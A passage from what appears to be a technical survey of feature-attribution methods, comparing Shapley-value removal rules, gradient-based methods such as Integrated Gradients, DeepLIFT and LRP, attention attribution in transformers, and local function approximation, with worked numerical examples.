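Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline removal, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem about f itself. One of its conditions, demand monotonicity, is that increasing a feature must not lower its score if the output never falls as that feature grows. If we replace this condition with proportionality, the unique method is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.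 The small function depends only on x1 + x2, so at (2, 1) proportionality requires (4/3, 2/3), whereas the baseline Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2). So even with the same baseline, the methods singled out by the two uniqueness theorems can give different scores.

A baseline also lets the user choose the comparison. For someone refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

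### Problems with both kinds of averaging

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a catch-22.

Marginal removal runs the model on inputs that could never occur. If a dataset contains x1, x2 and their product x3, removing x3 replaces it with values that are almost never the product of x1 and x2. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations make the models look fair.

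Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a separate distribution for every subset of features, and its scores depend on which features we choose to list. If x1 and x2 in the small function are independent and nearly always zero, conditional removal gives almost the same values as the baseline (0, 0), and the scores at (2, 1) are about (3/2, 1/2). If we then add a third feature that always equals x2, the scores become about 5/3 for x1 and 1/6 for each copy, because x1 now follows at least one copy in two thirds of the orders, and in those orders it adds 2 instead of 1. The two copies together receive about 1/3, less than x2 had alone, although the model's outputs on real data are the same.

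The list of features also explains an odd result in Sundararajan and Najmi, where conditional scores for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores for each. In their example, y scores 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but about 13.25 for y² + x. However, they explain the model y² using only the feature y, and the model x using only the feature x. If all three explanations include both features, y scores about 11.25 for y² and about 2 for x, which add up to the 13.25 for y² + x.

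However we fill in missing features, a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of changing a feature, as the fever and cough example showed. Kumar and colleagues give a single-feature example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is at its maximum, so increasing x would lower it, even though the Shapley value of 2 may suggest the opposite.

### True to the model or true to the data

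In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend having two rules on the grounds that each suits a different purpose. Marginal removal explains the particular model, while conditional removal shows which features carry information about the outcome, including features the model ignores.

Their example for explaining a model is a bank that refuses loans. They trained a model on LendingClub data to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The result is still useful to the applicant, who needs to know which changes will affect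 the bank's decision.

For the second purpose, they used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional removal also credits correlated genes that the model dropped.

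But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit with marginal scores by switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting this model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better by choosing a suitable model than by changing the removal rule.

Conditional scores can also reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index as an input, and conditional removal still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a correlated feature. But the score shows only a correlation, and Chen and colleagues mention that there are simpler ways to find correlations.

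Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by setting the features in S and letting their real-world effects follow. For the two coins, suppose that x2 causes x1. Setting x2 to 1 then makes x1 equal 1, and the scores are (1/4, 1/4). If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 does nothing to x1, and the scores are (1/2, 0). The data are the same in all these cases, so the data alone can't determine which scores are right. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also holds that measuring the importance of several features needs causal context.

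### Features that score without being relevant

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, reject Shapley values altogether as a way to explain predictions. They judge these values against a definition of feature relevance from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when we fix them at their current values. Dropping any feature from the set must break the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set.

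One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs x2 if x1 = 1, and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantees this output whatever x3 is, and no other minimal set of features does, so x1 and x2 are relevant and x3 is not.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional removal agree.

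| Features present | None | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8). The irrelevant feature x3 gets a positive score because x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely when x1 is unknown. It adds 1/4 when it comes first or follows only x2, and these two cases make up half of the orders.

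In this example x3 still has the smallest score. Their stronger claim is that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, and two features are enough to show this if the outputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. Let the output be 1 whenever x1 = 1, 0 at (0, 1) and 4 at (0, 0), with all four inputs equally likely. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. But fixing x1 lowers the average output by 1/2 if it comes first and raises it by 1/2 if it comes second, so x1 scores 0, while x2 scores −1/2. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports a case in which the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a general construction for functions with outputs of 0 and 1.

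The arithmetic is correct, but calling the scores misleading assumes that they should measure relevance in this logical sense. Shapley values divide the difference between an output and the average output, and x3 = 1 does affect what we should expect before we know x1. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* answers that scores should be tightly connected to relevance if they capture importance. That is a reasonable demand if the reader wants to know which features settled the decision, and the score of 0 for x1 in the two-feature example would certainly mislead such a reader.

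*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses other possible objections, including that the examples are artificial and that Shapley values have more than one definition. In response to the first, it reports initial experiments in which scores for publicly available classifiers were also misleading.

The second objection has more force. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the trouble to sets of features that should not count when we assign importance. We can exclude them by using a value function v(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to S never changes v(S), so the feature's Shapley value is always 0. In the three-feature example, the scores become (1/2, 1/2, 0). The counterexamples therefore count against averaging the output over absent features, not against Shapley's formula. But Huang and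 Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values that respect relevance would probably be impractical to compute, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently.

### Explanation as removal

Occlusion and LIME, like Shapley values, have to fill in missing features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee use this shared step to unify 26 existing methods. They describe each method by three independent choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

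| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey | One prediction | Fit an additive model |
| SHAP as defined | Conditional | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |

The behaviour can be a single prediction, but it can also be the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. A permutation test, for example, shuffles one column of a table and measures how much the model's error rises across the dataset. In the scheme, this is marginal removal of one feature at a time. Covert and colleagues also include methods that select a small set of important features instead of scoring each one.

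The three summaries in the table are closely related. Fitting an additive model gives Shapley values if the feature sets are weighted by the Shapley kernel, and occlusion scores if only the full set and the sets with one feature missing have any weight. For the small function with a zero baseline, the occlusion weighting leaves three outputs to match. The fit is −1 + 2z′1 + z′2, so the scores are (2, 1).

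The scheme also makes it easy to invent new methods. Covert and colleagues produced and compared more than 60 by combining choices from existing methods. The scheme shows exactly where two methods differ, but it doesn't make their scores match.

The framework covers 26 methods but leaves out those that never remove a feature, such as gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. It also leaves out models simple enough to read directly. Two of its removal rules fit badly. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME for tables replaces a value with a different one, so the replacement depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

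*Explaining by Removing* also argues for conditional rather than marginal averaging. Many models estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features, so v(S) should be the probability given only the features in S. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, only conditional removal is consistent with the laws of probability. In the coin example, if f = x1 is the probability of some event, then knowing that x2 = 1 tells us that x1 = 1, so the probability must be 1. Marginal removal gives 1/2, which would be correct only if the coins were independent.

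Janzing and colleagues could accept this proof and still prefer marginal removal, because the proof is about what someone should predict from partial information, while they want to know what the algorithm does with the numbers entered into it.

Conditional removal still needs a good estimate of the conditional distribution. One approach is to fill in the missing features with a generative model, as some methods do for images. Another is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. With a suitable training objective, the ideal second model gives exactly the conditional average of the first model's output.

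### Recent work and the case of text

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of the data where the removal rules agree. It repeatedly splits the data, as a decision tree does, to minimise the disagreement between two chosen methods. It builds on a 2025 framework by Fumagalli and colleagues that, like the removal scheme, separates how a method fills in features from how it treats joint effects.

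One example is the function f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is −1 or 1 and x4 tends to be close to x3. Considered alone, x4 contributes 2·x4 under marginal removal. Conditional removal adds the expected value of x3 given x4, because x4 carries information about x3. If we split the data into x3 = 1 and x3 = −1, the two rules agree, because x3 is constant within each part and x4 carries no further information about it.

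This helps when a few splits remove most of the dependence, but the explanation now compares an input with its own part of the data instead of the whole. For the two coins, a split on x2 leaves a part in which the output is always 1. Both rules then agree on (0, 0), but only because no difference is left to explain.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the choice instead of trying to remove it. They say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and propose a ten-item checklist for publishing the assumptions along with the scores.

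The choice is especially easy to see in text. Suppose a language model rates the sentiment of "The film was not good" and we want a score for "not". Deleting the word, as LIME does, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a random word from another text might give "The film was Tuesday good", and the score would then depend partly on how the model handles nonsense. A conditional fill would use words that fit the gap, such as "very", "surprisingly" or "not" itself. Another language model could supply them, but its guesses would then affect the score too. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as a possible reference. If the paraphrase is "The film was bad", the explanation is about why two sentences with much the same meaning get different ratings, rather than why the rating is low.

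## Ancona and colleagues: four gradient-based methods as one modified chain rule

Ancona and colleagues unify Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, four methods that the removal scheme of Covert, Lundberg and Lee leaves out. All four score every feature through backward passes, and the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. Occlusion and similar methods run the network separately for each feature, which can take hours for one image.

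### The backward rules of LRP and DeepLIFT

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It starts with the output score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose unit j adds up its inputs as zj = Σ wji xi + bj and then applies a nonlinearity f, such as a ReLU. In the version called ε-LRP, each unit i in the layer below receives

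ri = Σj [wji xi / (zj + ε·sign(zj))] · rj.

Each unit thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's sum. The small number ε only prevents division by zero, so we can ignore it below.

For the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 2 and the relevance to distribute is also 2. The first input contributes 2 to the sum and the second contributes 1, so the scores are (2, 1). They add up to 3, not 2, because the bias receives a relevance of −1, which is not redistributed to the inputs.

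DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline as well as on the input and hands back the difference between the two outputs. With bars for values on the baseline, its Rescale rule is

ri = Σj [wji (xi − x̄i) / (zj − z̄j)] · rj.

The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. On the small function, this gives (4/3, 2/3), as we saw when checking DeepLIFT for consistency.

The bias matters most near the corner of the ReLU. At (1, 0.01) the small function's output is 0.01, but ε-LRP gives x1 a score of 1 and the bias −1. At (1, −0.01) every ε-LRP score is zero. DeepLIFT gives x1 about 0.0099 at the first point and 0 at the second. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar example, a ReLU with a bias of −10, to argue that scores should not jump when the output barely changes.

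### Replacing the slopes in the chain rule

Neither rule mentions a gradient. Ancona and colleagues bring them together with the gradient methods by writing the gradient as a sum over paths. Every route from an input to the output passes through some weights and some nonlinearities, and the chain rule gives

∂(output)/∂xi = Σ over paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes f′(z)).

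A network from a later chapter, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, is a convenient example. For positive inputs, it computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = ½ [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2)].

At (3, 1) the sums inside the ReLUs are 2, −2 and 4, so the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The three paths from x1 contribute ½, 0 and ½, which add up to 1. The three paths from x2 contribute −½, 0 and ½, which add up to 0. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), as expected when x1 is the larger input.

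The modified chain rule keeps the paths and the weights but replaces each slope f′(z) with some other function g(z).

| Method | g(z) | Multiply the result by | Small function at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | f′(z) | xi | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | f′(z), averaging the whole gradient along the line from the baseline | xi − x̄i | (4/3, 2/3) |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | xi | (2, 1) |
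| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | xi − x̄i | (4/3, 2/3) |

Proposition 1 in the paper establishes the ε-LRP row. The proof works backwards from the output.

1. Suppose that the relevance of each unit j in some layer is its activity xj times mj, the modified derivative of the output with respect to xj. This holds at the output itself, where m = 1.
2. The ε-rule then gives a unit i one layer down the relevance Σj (wji xi / zj) · xj mj.
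3. But xj is f(zj), so xj/zj is exactly g(zj). The relevance is therefore xi · Σj wji g(zj) mj, which is again the unit's activity times a modified derivative.

Proposition 2 does the same for DeepLIFT. There was less to prove because Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown that DeepLIFT's "multipliers" combine by a chain rule. A multiplier is the contribution of an input divided by its change from the baseline. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinearity with one input, it is the change in output divided by the change in input, which is the g in the table.

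The four methods have a little less in common than the table suggests. Two of them use the ordinary gradient. Integrated Gradients also can't be computed in a single pass with any choice of g, because it averages the gradients from many passes.

### When the methods agree

According to Proposition 3, ε-LRP is the same as Gradient × Input if every nonlinearity is a ReLU, because f(z)/z is then 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, which is the ReLU's slope in both cases. By the same proposition, ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. The baseline input then gives every unit a value of zero, so DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to f(z)/z.

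All four methods coincide in a ReLU network without biases, which meets both conditions. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and its average is the same as the gradient at the input. The max network has this form, so at (3, 1), with a zero baseline, all four methods give (3, 0).

This agreement does not confirm that the scores are right, because the four methods must agree when they use the same g and there are no biases. Without x1 the output would be 1, so occlusion gives x1 a score of 2, not 3, and the Shapley values are (5/2, 1/2).

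ε-LRP can fail badly with nonlinearities that are not zero at z = 0, because the ratio f(z)/z becomes huge when z is close to 0. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 its slope is about 0.25, but f(z)/z is about 50, and at z = 0.001 the ratio is about 500. DeepLIFT avoids this by subtracting baseline values from f(z) and z before dividing. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful attributions with sigmoid or softplus (a smoothed ReLU that is above zero at z = 0), and they suspect that the huge ratios concentrate the scores on a few features.

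The relation between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is looser, and no proposition covers it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes along each path and then takes the average. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies. With one ReLU there is nothing to multiply, which is why both give (4/3, 2/3) on the small function. But as long as x2 isn't negative, a network could also compute the small function as

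ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − ReLU(1 − x1)).

Between the baseline and (2, 1), each of these three ReLUs has a DeepLIFT ratio of ½. One path from x1 goes through one ReLU and the other through two, so the modified derivative for x1 is ½ + ¼ = ¾ and its score is 3/2. The score for x2 is ½. The function has not changed, but DeepLIFT now gives (3/2, 1/2), which happen to be the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients still gives (4/3, 2/3).

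Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence on the implementation as a defect. They require that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance. The 2019 chapter acknowledges that neither DeepLIFT nor ε-LRP has this property in general, although ε-LRP has it in pure ReLU networks, where it equals Gradient × Input. In practice, people accept the defect for speed. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), on explaining vision models through concepts, still presents DeepLIFT as a single-point estimate that avoids the extra computation of Integrated Gradients.

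### Local and global attribution

Every method in the table ends by multiplying a derivative by the input, or by the input's difference from the baseline. Earlier papers defended this step partly on the grounds that it makes heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues object that the sharpness might come from the input image itself. They instead justify the multiplication on the grounds that it turns a local attribution into a global one.

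In their investment example, this changes the question from where to put the next dollar to how much of the final capital came from each investment.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), on neural networks in geoscience, points out that the units also differ, since a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input and an attribution has units of output. It gives the example of sin(x1) + cos(x2) at (0, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), so the output is sensitive only to x1, but its value of 1 comes entirely from cos(x2).

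The same function exposes a weakness of the global methods. With a zero baseline, they all give (0, 0) at this point because each multiplies by an input of zero. A feature whose value equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that zero is ambiguous, since it may be a real value or a placeholder for a missing one, and the network can't distinguish the two. They defend zero as a reasonable though arbitrary choice because networks usually output values near zero for an all-zero input.

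Local attributions suit someone who wants to change the output, for example by altering an image as little as possible to make it adversarial. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want global attributions for explanation.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues concluded from one image that even the global methods have different goals. They explained how a network with sigmoid units that classifies handwritten digits responded to a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion did not. The empty middle is a sensible clue for a zero, but that alone does not make Integrated Gradients the better method.

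Ancona and colleagues compared the methods by removing pixels in the order each method ranked them. The output changed faster with occlusion's ranking at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Removing a single pixel in the middle hardly matters while its neighbours are still there, but removing many together does.

This led them to a property with an adjustable size. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of n features,

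sum of the scores in the set = output at x − output with those n features set to zero.

If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

The methods in the table and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, in which case they are all equivalent (Proposition 4). In a linear model, a feature with weight ai contributes ai xi regardless of the other features, so every method gives it that score, and the scores for any set of features sum to the set's total contribution. For the small function, which is nonlinear, Sensitivity-1 requires the scores (2, 1), which sum to 3, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 2, so no method that gives each feature a single score can satisfy both.

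The proof has a gap because it assumes that every nonlinear model contains two features whose effects don't add up. The model x1² + x2² is nonlinear, yet the effects of its features do add up. At (2, 1), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (4, 1), which is right for every set of features, but Gradient × Input gives (8, 2). Curvature alone therefore makes only some of the methods fail, whereas no list of scores can be right for every set of features when the model contains a joint effect.

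### Testing the methods on trained networks

Since no method can satisfy Sensitivity-n everywhere, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input, replaced the features in each set with zero, and computed the correlation between the change in the output and the sum of those features' scores. They repeated this for n from one to about 80% of the features, and averaged over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

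For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each in four versions with different nonlinearities. They also used a convolutional network for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the much larger Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs. To judge whether IMDB film reviews are positive, they used a shallow network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a review word by word.

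Occlusion did best for very small sets, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Its result at n = 1 is perfect by definition, because the test at n = 1 is the same calculation as occlusion. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and the backward methods for effects that involve many features together.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results almost everywhere except on the LSTM, so DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster substitute for Integrated Gradients. In some networks, such as the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, Gradient × Input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods. In those networks, the slope at the input must be close to the average slope as a single pixel goes to zero. As Proposition 3 predicts, ε-LRP matched Gradient × Input in ReLU networks, but it failed with sigmoid and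 softplus.

The test also showed that inputs contain evidence against a class, because the signed scores correlated almost perfectly with the changes in output for at least some n. This counts against methods such as Deep Taylor Decomposition, which assumes that all evidence is positive. On Inception V3, however, every gradient-based method predicted the sign poorly, and the heatmaps were noisy.

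On the shallow IMDB network, all methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. The network had evidently learned to add up the words mostly independently of context, so Proposition 4's linear case does occur in practice, at least in a very simple network.

Correlation ignores scale. A method that doubled all its scores would do just as well, so the test can't detect the kind of error that makes Gradient × Input sum to 3 on the small function. The zero baseline also means different things in different datasets. Ancona and colleagues scaled the MNIST images so that the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, which makes a "removed" pixel mid-grey. Removing background pixels in the middle of the digit 0 therefore turns them grey, which may be why it affected the output.

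### Where multiplication breaks the rule

The sum over paths assumes that the weights are constants. In an LSTM, one activity multiplies another, and the modified chain rule has no g for that. Ancona and colleagues left the ordinary derivative in place at such points and found that DeepLIFT then loses completeness. Their example is

ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2).

At (2, 2) the two factors are 1 and 2, so the output is 2. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor.

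- For x1, the DeepLIFT ratio is ½, because the sum inside the first ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1. The score is 2 × ½ × 2 = 2.
- For x2, the ratio is 1, so the score is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

The scores sum to 4, twice the output, because each factor receives credit for the whole product. Integrated Gradients gives (3/2, 1/2), which sums to 2, because it averages the gradients as both factors grow from the baseline.

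The 2019 chapter notes that DeepLIFT's inventors designed it for feed-forward networks without multiplications. The chapter adds that the gradient formulation extends the method to other networks but does not guarantee sensible results there.

### Attention

This limitation became much more serious with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, because multiplication is central to it. In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average:

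A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV.

The queries Q, keys K and values V are all computed from the input, and d is the length of a key. When one token's query closely matches another's key, the corresponding attention weight in A is large. The output O is the average of the values, weighted by A. So the layer multiplies activities by each other twice, with a softmax in between.

Researchers have handled this in two main ways. Ali and colleagues proposed the simpler one, called CP-LRP, in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values. This keeps attention entirely within Ancona and colleagues' framework, since a constant attention weight is just another weight on a path. However, the method ignores how the input determined the attention weights. If we treat ReLU(x1 − 1) in the example above as the attention weight, the scores are (0, 2), although the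 output would be zero without x1.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well. It keeps the ε-rule for linear steps and adds a rule for each of the other operations.

| Operation | AttnLRP's rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two activities | Half of the relevance to each factor | The Shapley value of a product with a zero baseline |
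| Softmax | Gradient × Input for that layer, with the remainder going to a bias | The softmax is not zero when its inputs are |
| Normalisation layer | Relevance passes through unchanged | Linearising at the input would lose about 99% of it to a bias |
| Nonlinearity with one input | Relevance passes through unchanged | Only one input can receive it |

In the example at (2, 2), the output of 2 splits into 1 for each factor. The second factor passes its 1 to x2. In the first factor, x1 contributes 2 and the bias contributes −1 to a sum of 1, so x1 gets 2 and the bias gets −1. The scores are (2, 1), which add up to the output when the bias's share is included. Gradient × Input gives (4, 2), twice these scores.

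That factor of two shows how to express AttnLRP in terms of gradients. The backward pass runs as usual, except that it halves the derivative at every product, uses f(z)/z in place of the derivative at the nonlinearities, and treats the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant. The result is then multiplied by the input. LXT, a software library for AttnLRP, adopted this formulation and credits it to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). According to LXT's *Quickstart*, it gives the same results as the original rules more efficiently. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same formulation to score the inputs of a forecasting model.

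So AttnLRP still fits the framework broadly, as the input times a modified derivative, but it falls outside the formula that Ancona and colleagues wrote down, which modifies only the slopes of nonlinearities with one input. They thought that adjusting LRP for multiplications would require custom code and break the chain-rule formulation. The 2025 reformulation suggests they were too pessimistic, though somebody must still choose a rule for each new kind of operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce that work by attaching rules to the elementary operations that standard software records, instead of to whole layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations should also attribute relevance to position. Having a rule for every operation doesn't guarantee good attributions. For example, LXT lists Qwen 3, a family of language models, as giving attributions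 skewed towards the first token.

The halving rule also makes the wiring problem worse. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 12 to x3 and splits the other 12 equally between x1 and x2, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the scores are (12, 6, 6). Splitting the output equally among all three inputs in one step would give each its Shapley value of 8.

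You and colleagues confirmed the effect on two digit classifiers that have identical weights and no softmax but multiply Q, K and V in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Real transformers have a softmax between the two products, so the order of multiplication is fixed. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the rule more than an error in any deployed explanation.

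Which treatment of attention is better depends on the test. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of their scores, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two curves. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 2, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for Gradient × Input. In a vision transformer, most of the improvement came from adding the γ-rule, which amplifies positive contributions at linear layers to suppress noise. It raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, against 6.19 for AttnLRP. The γ-rule alters the weights, which the modified chain rule leaves unchanged. Sarpong and Commey warn that under certain LRP rules a feature with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

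You and colleagues instead compared the scores with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to tokens. On short film-review sentences, with the language model BERT, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length IMDB reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients had a correlation near zero on both datasets. They attribute much of the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP to the softmax rule, because ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

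But leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long texts. When You and colleagues removed words from the IMDB reviews in sequence, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Ancona and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in their digit classifier, where occlusion found the best single pixels but did worse once many pixels were removed.

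## Han and colleagues: attribution as local approximation of a model

The modified chain rule of Ancona and colleagues covers gradient-based methods, and the removal scheme of Covert, Lundberg and Lee covers occlusion, but neither covers both. Han and colleagues offer one description for both families. In their account, every method approximates the complicated model f with a simple model g on a chosen set of altered inputs, and the attribution is the list of g's weights.

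### The definition and the eight methods

They call this local function approximation and define it as

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z.

G is a class of simple models that includes the linear models for all eight methods. The random alteration ξ is added to the input x or multiplied by it, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input.

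Two of the eight methods are new to this report. SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages the gradients at those copies. This reduces the noise that appears in heatmaps when gradients fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws noisy copies of the input from a Gaussian, runs the model on them and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. Unlike LIME, it does not penalise complicated explanations, and it does not weight the copies by distance because most of them are already close to the input.

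The last column below gives the scores for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), with zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the loss compares | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise (here with standard deviation 1) | Slopes | (0.92, 0.92) |
| C-LIME | The same | Outputs | (0.92, 0.92) |
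| Integrated Gradients | All features times one random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Slopes | (2, 1) |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs | (5/3, 2/3), with the weights used earlier |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs | (3/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Changes in output | (2, 1) |

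### Gradient matching

LIME and its relatives compare the outputs of f and g. The gradient-based methods use only slopes, so for them Han and colleagues use the gradient-matching loss:

ℓ = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²,

where both gradients are with respect to ξ. If the slopes agree throughout the neighbourhood, f and g can differ only by a constant. Researchers had used this loss to train generative models, and to train one network to imitate another, but Han and colleagues believe that they were the first to apply it to interpretability.

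SmoothGrad is the easiest case to derive.

1. The alteration is x + ξ, so the slope of f with respect to ξ is simply the gradient of f at the noisy copy. The slope of a linear g is its list of weights, w, everywhere.
2. The task is therefore to find the w that minimises the average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖².
3. The derivative of this average with respect to w is −2 times the average of ∇f(x + ξ) − w. It is zero when w equals the average of ∇f(x + ξ), which is SmoothGrad.

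As the noise shrinks to zero, the attribution becomes the gradient at x. For Integrated Gradients, the perturbation ξ multiplies the input instead. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to ξi is xi · ∂f/∂xi. Averaging this slope along the line from zero to x gives the Integrated Gradients score.

C-LIME gives the same attributions as SmoothGrad without computing a gradient. When the noise in each feature is independent with variance σ², the regression slope for feature i is the covariance of that feature with the output, divided by σ². By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, that covariance equals σ² times the average of ∂f/∂xi. Dividing by σ² leaves the average gradient. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods agree at any input if they use the same Gaussian and unlimited samples. With limited samples, SmoothGrad converged faster in their experiments.

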